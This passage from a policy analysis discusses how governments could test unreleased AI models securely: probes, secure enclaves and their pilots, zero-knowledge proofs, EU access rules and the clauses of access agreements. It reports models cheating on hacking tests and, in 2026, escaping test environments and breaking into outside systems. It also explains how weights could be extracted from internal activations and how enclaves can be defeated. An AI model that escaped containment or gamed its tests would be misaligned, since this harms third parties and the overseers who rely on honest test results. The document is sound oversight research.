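3. A small program called a probe learns to tell the two groups apart from those values.
4. The computers apply the probe to the transcripts of the hacking test and return one number, such as the share of runs in which the model appeared to suspect a test.

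Still without seeing the model's weights, the testers could then ask for a second analysis that weakens the suspicion by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal values. If the model behaves worse afterwards, the original score was probably too favorable.

The results have to be summaries, because raw internal values can reveal the weights. Many steps in a language model multiply a list of numbers *x* by a fixed table of weights *M* to produce a new list, *y = Mx*. If each list has 10,000 entries, *M* has 100 million. A tester who obtained *x* and *y* for 10,000 tokens, the length of a single long document, could arrange them as the columns of two square tables, *X* and *Y*, and calculate *M = YX⁻¹*, provided that the input lists were linearly independent.

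At two bytes per number, *X* and *Y* total 400 megabytes, which would fit under a limit of one gigabyte a day. The tester would get only 0.01% of a trillion-parameter model, and taking the rest in the same way would take about 11 years. But a competitor could learn something about the design from even one table, so the developer has to check the output of each analysis.

The main drawback of this arrangement is that developer staff have to read every analysis before it runs, and testers who find something surprising need approval for the next step. The developer also learns what the testers are looking for. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could analyse or summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. This might speed up the work, but the testers would have to trust that AI system as well.

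### How a secure enclave works

In the arrangements so far, at least one side has to show its secrets to the other. A secure enclave is meant to protect both. Trask and colleagues start with two ways in which the owner of a computer can cheat the people who use it: by reading their data, or by running a different program from the one promised and sending back false results. An enclave guards against both roughly as follows:

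1. One party starts the enclave, usually on a cloud company's computers. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other privileges.
2. As the software loads, each layer calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of the next layer before handing over control. The chip signs the hashes with a private key based on secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer publishes certificates, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip. This signed report is the attestation.
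3. The enclave creates a new pair of keys and puts the public one in the report. Anything that someone encrypts with it can be read only inside that enclave.
4. The developer and the tester each supply a random number for the report to include, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. Each of them compares the hashes with the values that the agreed software should produce.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the tester sends the encrypted questions.
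6. Both sides approve the code for the test, and the enclave runs it. The chip encrypts everything in memory, so the owner of the computer sees only scrambled data.
7. The agreed results go to the agreed recipients. The enclave shuts down and destroys its memory key.

Step 4 raises the same matching problem as Huawei's equipment did. If the software's source code is public and its builds are repeatable, the tester can calculate the expected hashes independently.

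Step 6 is awkward because the developer may not want to show the code that runs its model, and the tester may not want to show the code that scores the answers. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. These functions perform simple operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and can't send anything out of the enclave. The tester can then be fairly confident that the developer's hidden code won't leak the questions, without knowing what that code calculates.

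Both sides still have to trust the manufacturer for the lowest layers of a chip's software, which are closed. The scheme also assumes that the manufacturer and the cloud company don't conspire against the users.

### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which was deliberately tiny. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a public model from 2019 whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, as a stand-in for its own models. The UK institute used five rows of a public biology dataset instead of secret questions. The partners ran the test on an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud.

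The joint session took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the model and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest writing, reviewing and approving the code. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code but not its dataset, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). The institute could see the model's design, though not its weights. Revealing the design did no harm with GPT-2, but a developer would object if the model were secret.

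In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such tests in which both sides had real secrets to protect (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions from MLCommons, a group that produces AI benchmarks. No model had processed the questions before, and they covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI institute ran a separate test of the same model, using its own questions about harmful content in the Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the questions nor the responses, and the testers didn't see the weights. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers themselves, rather than receiving only a score.

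The pilot used one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google hasn't published Flash Lite's size, but that memory would hold fewer than 80 billion parameters at one byte each. Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller models and had been on sale since 2025, so the pilot didn't have to keep the existence of an unreleased model secret.

Neither pilot measured how much the enclave slowed the model down, and both teams instead quote an Nvidia figure of less than 5%. Even if that figure is right for one chip, it may not hold for a trillion-parameter model spread over 13 or more. Trask and colleagues name such clusters as the next milestone. The 2024 team had already warned that the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about the model.

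The 2026 pilot also depended heavily on Google, which developed the model, owned the data centre, and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation report. Rewriting the model's software to use only open components was too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all of the software. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the exact builds of the enclave's operating system. Trask and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, disclose all of these limits. The pilot shows that a developer and a government institute can agree on the procedure and carry it out. But a government that suspected Google of wanting to read its questions would have had to rely on Google for part of the evidence.

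A partner government could insist on another company's cloud and an independent verifier. It may soon have more help with this, since NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

### What can break an enclave

In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat several widely used enclaves by placing a small device between the processor and its memory to watch or manipulate the encrypted data passing through. In some cases, the researchers recovered the secret keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can run ordinary software on an unprotected computer and forge a report that the computer is a genuine enclave. A developer that trusted the report would send its weights to the attacker.

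Intel and AMD, which make the processors, replied that their products were not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. An enclave's security therefore depends on the security of the building it is in. This matters most when a government hosts the enclave itself so that the developer needn't trust it with a readable copy of the model, because the government would then have the physical access that the attacks require. A data centre that belongs to neither side is a better place for the enclave, if both trust its guards.

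An enclave also prevents the developer from checking whether anyone is using testing as cover for real cyberattacks. The two sides could install an agreed filter inside the enclave to block such attacks, but hacking tests would set it off constantly. They could also limit how much text leaves the enclave, or release only scores. But scores alone can hide cheating, and in July 2026 the UK institute reported finding models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. A model that finds the answer in a stray file gets the same score as one that breaks into the system, and testers need the transcript to tell the difference.

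Charnock and colleagues also point out that everyone involved has to be online at the same time, which is inconvenient for a team in Singapore and a developer in California. If the testers change their code, both sides have to approve it again.

### Fingerprints that tie the tested model to the public one

Comparing hashes of the weights can show whether the model later released to the public is the one a government tested. SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, which a developer can safely give to any government.

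At the time of the test, an attested machine could calculate separate hashes of the weights, the system prompt, the filters and the software that runs the model. After the release, the machines that serve the public could calculate and sign hashes of the same parts, and any difference would show which part had changed. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* recommends also checking the model's hash before a test, so that nobody can substitute a simpler or tamer model.

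Comparing hashes can't distinguish a harmless change from a dangerous one, because either changes the hash completely. If the developer stores each weight less precisely to save money, the files no longer match, even though the model may behave almost identically. An enclave could take the tested weights, apply a rounding program that both sides had inspected, and sign a statement that the weights with the new hash were produced from those with the old one. In principle, the same method could document how a developer retrained a public model into a reduced-safeguard version, although retraining takes far more computing power than rounding.

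A large service runs on thousands of machines, and each attestation covers only one. The developer could attest ten machines that run the model as claimed and serve most customers from others. To detect this, testers would have to send ordinary queries at unpredictable times and require proof of which machine answered.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure devices for AI hardware that could verify that a test ran on a particular model, while hiding the model from the tester and the test questions from the developer. The devices could also verify that a developer ran agreed tests at regular intervals during training. This would give a partner government evidence about an unreleased model long before the model was finished.

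### Proofs that a stated model gave a stated answer

Attestation depends on the secrecy of a key inside a chip. A zero-knowledge proof, the kind of proof that physicists adapted for comparing warheads, can replace that with mathematics. For an AI model it would work as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights. Like a hash, this fixes them without revealing them.
2. A tester sends a question, and the model answers.
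3. The developer's computers translate every step of the model's calculation into equations and produce a short file, the proof. It shows that the committed weights turn this question into this answer.
4. The tester checks the proof on an ordinary computer, without seeing any weights.

A developer that had secretly used another model would have only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof. Nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer or a cloud company.

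Step 3 is the difficult one, because producing the proof takes much more computation than running the model. Haochen Sun and colleagues reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. One pass can cover a whole finished answer rather than a single token. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a trillion-parameter model would need about 19 hours per answer, and 500 answers would take one machine 400 days. Faster methods may have reduced these times since. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still thought that privacy-preserving tools, including these proofs, would probably have to become more efficient before testers could rely on them at scale.

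The tester could ask for fewer proofs. Suppose the developer commits to all 10,000 answers from a test, and the tester then requests proofs for 50 chosen at random. If another model wrote 5% of the answers, there is a 92% chance that the sample includes at least one of those. At 19 hours each, the 50 proofs would take ten machines about four days.

However, zero-knowledge proofs don't keep the questions secret from the developer, who has to know a question to produce the proof. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* notes that two leading proposals assume that the model's owner sees the whole audit. A proof also shows only that the model gave the answer, not that the answer reflects the model's full ability.

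Homomorphic encryption would hide the questions, because it lets a computer calculate with data it can't read. In 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* considered the technique far from ready for modern language models.

### 500 secret questions and ten working days

Suppose a partner government has ten working days to test an unreleased trillion-parameter model on 500 secret questions. Of these, 400 require written answers, and 100 are practical tasks in which the model tries to break into a copy of a government network. As in the earlier example, the model attempts each question 20 times, which makes 10,000 attempts and about 100 million tokens of output. At 1,000 tokens a second, one full run takes about 28 hours. The set-up times below are optimistic assumptions.

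With a hosted interface, the testers get their accounts on day 1 and try a few questions. The developer allows 2,500 attempts a day, so the full test runs from day 2 to day 5. On day 6 the testers read the transcripts and find 60 questions that the model refused or that had a missing file. They correct these questions and have four days to rerun them, which is enough time to try several wordings.

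By then, the developer's servers have received all 500 questions and the layout of the practice networks. Its staff can also see which 60 questions the testers repeated, and can guess why. The government has the answers, but it has to trust the developer about which model wrote them.

In the sealed-copy arrangement, the government has already built its secure room and bought the chips. Installing the model takes three days, with an engineer from the developer present. The first run ends on day 5, and the testers read the transcripts on day 6. They finish a second run on day 8 and spend the last two days retraining the model to look for hidden abilities.

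The developer learns nothing about the test questions unless the government tells it. The government can record a hash of the weights it tested and later compare it with the hash of the public model's weights. But the government could also have studied the model's design or made another copy, and the developer has no reliable way to find out.

With an enclave, both sides spend three days reviewing code and checking the attestation. If the enclave slows the run by 5%, the run takes 29 hours instead of 28 and ends on day 5. The testers read the answers on day 6, and both sides approve the revised code on day 7. A second run ends on day 9, which leaves a day for checking.

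This assumes that the enclave can hold a model of this size, which the pilots didn't test. For the 100 practical tasks, the practice networks would also have to run inside the enclave, because any commands the model sent outside could carry secrets with them. If that can't be arranged in time, the government has to drop those tasks and run only the 400 written ones.

| | Hosted interface | Sealed copy | Enclave |
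|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer learns | All the questions, the answers and the practice networks | What the government chooses to tell it | The visible code, the running time and any results that the two sides agree to share |
| What the government learns | The answers | The answers, the weights and the design | The answers or only the scores, as agreed |
| Evidence that it tested the right model | The developer's word | The hash of the copy it ran | An attestation, if it trusts the chipmaker and the verifier |
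| Time for changes | Four days, with no approval needed | Four days, with no approval needed | Four days, one of them for approval |
| What could still go wrong later | The questions leak or enter training data | A hidden copy of the weights remains | Someone has broken the enclave and nobody notices |

The government could combine arrangements. It could send its less sensitive written questions through the hosted interface, where it can quickly correct mistakes, and save the enclave for questions that would reveal what it fears. By the time it submitted the secret questions, it would have tested its instructions and scoring on the less sensitive ones, so it would need fewer rounds of approval.

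The practical tasks are harder to match to an arrangement. Running them through a hosted interface would show the developer where the government's networks are weak, and neither enclave pilot included similar tasks. The government could build mock networks that run software similar to its own and test the model on those through the hosted interface. It would learn how good the model is at breaking into networks of that type, but not whether the model could break into the government's own.

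## What must an access agreement say that a document agreement does not?

A document agreement mostly covers who may read a document and whether they may pass it on. An access agreement must also cover what testers may do with a working model and its answers. The most detailed public rules on this are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

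### What the European Commission can demand

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is complying with the act, if the information it has already requested is insufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for refusing. The AI Office may choose to talk to the developer first about its own tests and safeguards.

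The 2026 regulation adds the details. The Commission can demand:

- queries through an interface;
- internal access;
- the source code;
- the weights;
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running.

The European Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. A March draft of its implementing regulation already included interfaces, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), and the final text kept all four.

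The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the model, a term that has no equivalent in a document agreement. The 100 million tokens in the earlier example take about 28 hours at 1,000 tokens a second but almost 12 days at 100 tokens a second, which is more time than many testers get.

Developers may not impose technical or other limits that materially impede the evaluation. A filter that blocked every hacking question would probably break this rule, although the regulation doesn't mention versions of a model with reduced safeguards.

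The Commission can require a developer to disable any logging that could track the evaluation, to the extent needed to protect confidentiality and the integrity of the test. The draft rules would have let it demand that developers "disable and remove" such logging, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

Developers get fewer protections. Access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. If the Commission is considering a fine, the developer has at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft. But the regulation doesn't provide for a hearing before the developer has to grant access to its model.

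The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate appointments, because many organisations with experience of unreleased models gained it under contracts with developers. The experts must declare their interests and keep adequate security procedures. The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

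The rules on confidential documents are much more specific. A developer that faces a fine can have outside lawyers, economists and technical experts read the Commission's file without redactions. The developer must name them in advance, and they may not show the documents to its staff and may use them only for the case and related proceedings. They have to report any job they take with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation. Companies whose documents are in the file can mark their secrets, and they have a week to object if the Commission wants to disclose a marked passage.

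The regulation has no comparable rules for a copy of a model. It requires outside experts to keep what they learn confidential, but it doesn't specify where the Commission must store the weights or when it must delete them. It also doesn't address whether the Commission may train another model on the model's answers, or what it must do with software flaws that the model finds.

### Does the power cover unreleased models?

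Article 92 applies only to general-purpose AI models. The act's definition of these models, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 97*, excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Placing a model on the market roughly means making it available in the EU for the first time. Apollo Research explains that Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service.

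On a narrow reading of the act, the Commission has no right to test a model before its release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

The Commission reads the act more broadly. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes it as saying that developers of advanced models have duties "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the act, gives this view some support. It excludes models used for the "sole purpose" of research and development, but states that the most powerful models should always be subject to the relevant duties (text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). However, a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it.

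Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, offers a more detailed argument:

1. Developers don't only study their new models. Their staff also use them, for example to write software or help build the next model.
2. To make a model useful for such work, the developer builds it into a system with tools and permissions.
3. When staff start using that system, the developer has arguably put it into service.
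4. Under Recital 97, a model inside a system that its developer has put into service counts as placed on the market.

If this is right, the exclusion can end months before the public gets the model. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

However, the same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A model that helps to write a commercial product might meet that condition, while one that only summarises staff meetings probably wouldn't. The act also applies to models in the EU, so it might not cover a model that only staff in California use. Pistillo considers the question open.

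Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March, lets engineers in California and Dublin use it from 1 April and releases it on 1 June. The Commission can't demand access until June on the narrow reading, but it might be able to do so in April on Pistillo's. The Commission's statement about the model's whole lifetime could justify an even earlier demand, or it could mean only that after the release the Commission may review how the developer handled the training.

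The Commission's officials have been more cautious about enforcement. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," one told Euronews, adding that the act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. A model that stays contained would then not face enforcement until its release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines don't settle the matter, since they barely explain duties during development, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

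Two incidents in the summer of 2026 may provide a test case. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Formal investigations could start in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. If it succeeds, it will have a stronger case for testing unreleased models.

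Until then, the EU will probably have to negotiate for early access, as ENISA did. Partner governments without a similar law have to negotiate anyway.

### An agreement between three parties

Two regulators can agree to exchange documents without making the company a party. An access agreement must involve the developer, which has to run or deliver the model, and the developer's home government, which may be able to forbid access.

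Some private contracts offer a starting point. Brundage and colleagues recommend that agreements with auditors specify what the auditors may examine, how they may use and store information, when the company can restrict access, and who is liable for a breach. They also want independent mediators to resolve disputes quickly. Developers and testers negotiate most of these contracts individually and keep them confidential, though OpenAI has published excerpts from its own. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has proposed common minimum terms in a standard called AEF-1.

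The table compares the clauses that a cross-border agreement would need with the document practices described earlier.

| Clause | Closest equivalent for documents | Can governments adapt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Custody and deletion of copies | The FDA asks for leaked documents to be returned or destroyed | Partly: the clause must also cover retrained versions |
| Permitted uses | The Federal Reserve shares some reports for supervision only | Partly: the clause must separate testing from using the model |
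| Named and vetted staff | Scientists visiting the FDA sign confidentiality and financial-interest statements | Yes, with stricter vetting |
| Query logs | The Federal Reserve records what it sent and to whom | No: that record doesn't show what the reader does |
| Ownership of findings | A regulator writes and controls its own assessment report | Partly: document agreements don't deal with newly found software flaws |
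| Originator control | The FDA forbids recipients to pass documents to other agencies without a commitment | Partly: a transcript has more than one originator |
| Freedom of information | EMA promises to rely on exceptions in EU transparency law | Yes |
| Export authorisation | Export rules can cover reactor documents | Partly: the model may change during the test |
| Notice of a breach | The FDA requires notice within a day | Yes, but both sides need it, and sooner |
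| Interrupted access | None, because the reader keeps the document | No |

### Copies, uses and staff

The simplest custody clause denies the partner government a copy of the weights. If the government does get a copy, the agreement should list the machines that may hold it and set a date for destroying it.

The agreement also has to define what counts as a copy of the model. Testers who retrain the model create new weights with most of the old abilities. They may also save some of the model's internal values, which could reveal part of the weights, and their computers may make automatic backups. The government would have to delete all of these. Public-records laws may require an agency to keep the evidence behind its decisions, so the agreement could let it keep the test transcripts and a hash of the weights.

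A ban on operational use needs examples, because testing a model and using it can look the same. The agreement could allow testers to use the model to attack practice networks on an agreed list, but forbid them to use it to attack real networks or write intelligence reports. Some cases are less clear, such as when the model finds a flaw in software that the partner's hospitals use. The government should be free to protect the hospitals, even though that is a practical use of the result.

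A ban on distillation needs an exception too. Institutes often use AI judges to score answers, and a team might want to train a small judge on its transcripts. The agreement could allow judges that output only a score and require the government to delete them after the test.

For staff, Brundage and colleagues suggest using clean teams and clean rooms, as companies do in mergers. A clean team sees the other company's secrets but takes no part in decisions where knowing them would create a conflict of interest. It works in a clean room, an isolated physical or digital space for studying the material.

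A government's clean team would have no role in offensive hacking, subsidies for domestic AI developers or fines against the developer. It could give ministers its conclusions but not the transcripts. The agreement could also copy the EU's three-year reporting rule, so that the developer would know if a tester went to work for a competitor.

This may be hard for a small country, where the few people who can test a model's hacking skills may already work for the intelligence service. The government may also refuse to give their names to a foreign company. It could instead give the names to the developer's home government, which would vet the people and confirm to the developer that everyone on the list was acceptable.

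### Query logs and findings

The EU's rule favours the government, which can have the query logs turned off, while most developers would probably prefer to record everything.

A compromise is to split the log. The developer would record the time and length of each exchange, while the government would keep the full text in encrypted form. A third party that both trust would hold one of the two keys needed to read the text. If the government had announced a test of 150,000 exchanges and the developer counted 400,000, the developer could ask the third party to inspect a sample. The third party would report only whether the questions matched the test plan.

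The agreement should also forbid the developer to train on anything it records, though without an enclave the government couldn't check.

Findings about the model can belong to the government that made them, like a regulator's assessment report. But software flaws found during testing affect people outside the agreement, so a clause could require the testing government to tell the software's maker within a few days and not to exploit the flaw in the meantime. The home government would want to know at the same time, since its own hospitals may use the same software.

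Intelligence agencies sometimes keep flaws secret so that they can exploit them. A government might agree not to do this with flaws the model finds, but keep the option for flaws its own staff discover. If its hackers later exploited a flaw the model had found, the government could claim that they had discovered it independently.

The testers may also find a way around the model's safeguards. They should tell the developer quickly, so that it can fix the problem before release.

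### Who controls the results?

Originator control means that a recipient may not pass information on without the supplier's consent. When a company shares a dossier, the company is clearly the supplier. A test transcript contains the partner government's questions and the answers of the developer's model, and the home government may have supplied some of the tasks, so both governments and the developer have a reason to want control over the transcript.

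One solution is to set different rules for sharing transcripts and results. Anyone who wanted to share a full transcript would need consent from both the developer and the partner government. The partner could share scores and conclusions on its own authority, after the developer had checked them for secrets. If the partner needed the developer's consent for those too, the developer could suppress a bad result.

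OpenAI made such a check before the evaluator METR published a review of the company's methods for testing its gpt-oss models. It had METR remove a comparison with an unpublished draft, which the company considered confidential. According to METR (2025), the conclusions stayed the same. The case suggests that a review can protect secrets without changing the result, but the arrangement relied partly on trust. In a later report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) described only an "informal understanding" that OpenAI was checking for confidentiality and intellectual property.

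OpenAI describes a review for "confidentiality and accuracy". A developer that thinks its model is safe may regard an unfavourable conclusion as inaccurate, so an access agreement should list the grounds on which the developer can remove text. It could let the developer correct factual errors but not change conclusions. It could also adopt the EU's one-week deadline for objections and send disputes to a mediator. A government also needs the right to warn its hospitals or banks immediately about a serious danger.

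Freedom-of-information clauses are easier to adapt. The agreement can name the exemptions the government will rely on for transcripts, logs and the agreement itself. But if a journalist asks for all test results on a particular unreleased model and the agency replies that they are confidential, the journalist learns that the model exists. Britain's law allows an agency, under some exemptions, to neither confirm nor deny that it has the information. Partner governments without such a rule might have to keep fewer records.

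### Export licences, accidents and interruptions

After the export-control order of June 2026, a partner government would want the home government's written permission before a test starts. Brundage and colleagues warn that export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see, so the permission should cover each tester's nationality.

An access agreement should also cover new versions of the model. If a licence names the version of 3 March and the developer supplies an improved one on 10 March, the testers might have to stop and wait for another licence. The home government is unlikely to give up its right to withdraw permission, but it could promise reasons and a few days' notice except in an emergency.

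An access agreement's breach clauses have to cover breaches caused by the model itself, which can't happen with a document. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had acted beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside partners. Some hacking tests deliberately lower safeguards, which makes such accidents more dangerous.

The agreement should therefore require the partner government to tell the developer within hours if a model escapes or someone steals an access key, and the developer to tell the government just as quickly if test questions leak. Both need to know who will warn the victims and who will pay for the damage. These responsibilities could be hard to negotiate, because the developer may have removed the safeguards and the government may have connected the model to the internet.

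A developer may fail to report even when the law requires it. Soares writes that OpenAI did not submit a report that the AI Act required, after its models escaped from a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

To allow for interruptions, the agreement should guarantee a number of working days with the model and not count days when the model is unavailable. AEF-1 suggests at least 20 working days for substantially new systems, and the EU's code of practice also suggests at least 20, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

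The agreement should list the reasons the developer can suspend access, such as a stolen key or an order from its own government. The developer should keep the tested version for perhaps two months so that the testers can resume. If they can't resume, the testing government should be able to keep its transcripts and announce that the test was incomplete, and the developer shouldn't be able to advertise the model as tested.

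Brundage and colleagues go further for private audits. They want auditors to draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. A partner government could draw the same conclusion when a developer interrupts access, but that would be unfair if the home government had ordered the interruption.

### Which promises could hardware enforce?

One objection to these clauses is that nobody can check compliance once a foreign state has a copy of the weights. The state can ban operational use and then secretly run another copy. The developer would also find it hard to sue, because states are often immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts unless they have agreed to them.

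Under a document agreement, the FDA can't verify that a foreign agency has deleted what it received, because the FDA can't search that agency's computers for copies. Access agreements have the same weakness, but a hidden copy of a model can do far more harm than a hidden dossier, so a promise to delete readable weights is not enough.

With an enclave, the government never gets readable weights. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) proposes a system for parties that distrust each other. The system seals the agreed rules inside the protected environment and includes them in the attestation, so each party can check them and know they can't change later. In Microsoft's Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, by contrast, participants or administrators can vote to change the rules.

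In principle, a system like this could enforce several of the clauses:

- **Custody:** the weights stay encrypted, and the enclave destroys its key at the end.
- **Permitted uses:** the enclave runs only approved test code and stops after, say, 200,000 exchanges.
- **Staff:** only people with registered security keys can log in.
- **Logs:** the enclave records only what the parties have agreed to record.

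A limit on exchanges would make distillation harder but would not prevent it. In 2025, OpenAI gave Apollo access to the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models under comparable limits on time and rate, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025).

Fixed rules can also make mistakes harder to correct. If the testers discover on the last day that 60 tasks were faulty, they can't extend the test unless both sides approve a new enclave with new rules.

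Hardware could also give the partner government some protection against interruptions. If a neutral company hosted the enclave, the developer couldn't end the test early by closing an account. But the host could still switch the machine off, and might have to if the home government ordered it.

The other clauses depend on what people do outside the machine. An enclave can't force a government to report a software flaw, keep a transcript from its intelligence agencies or refuse a freedom-of-information request.

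To protect anything that leaves the enclave, the developer mostly has to rely on the partner government wanting to test the next model. Wanting future access gives the government a good reason to keep its promises, as it does for regulators that exchange documents. But this incentive is weaker if the government expects to lose access anyway, and after the White House's request in September, even a close ally of the United States has reason to think it might lose access.
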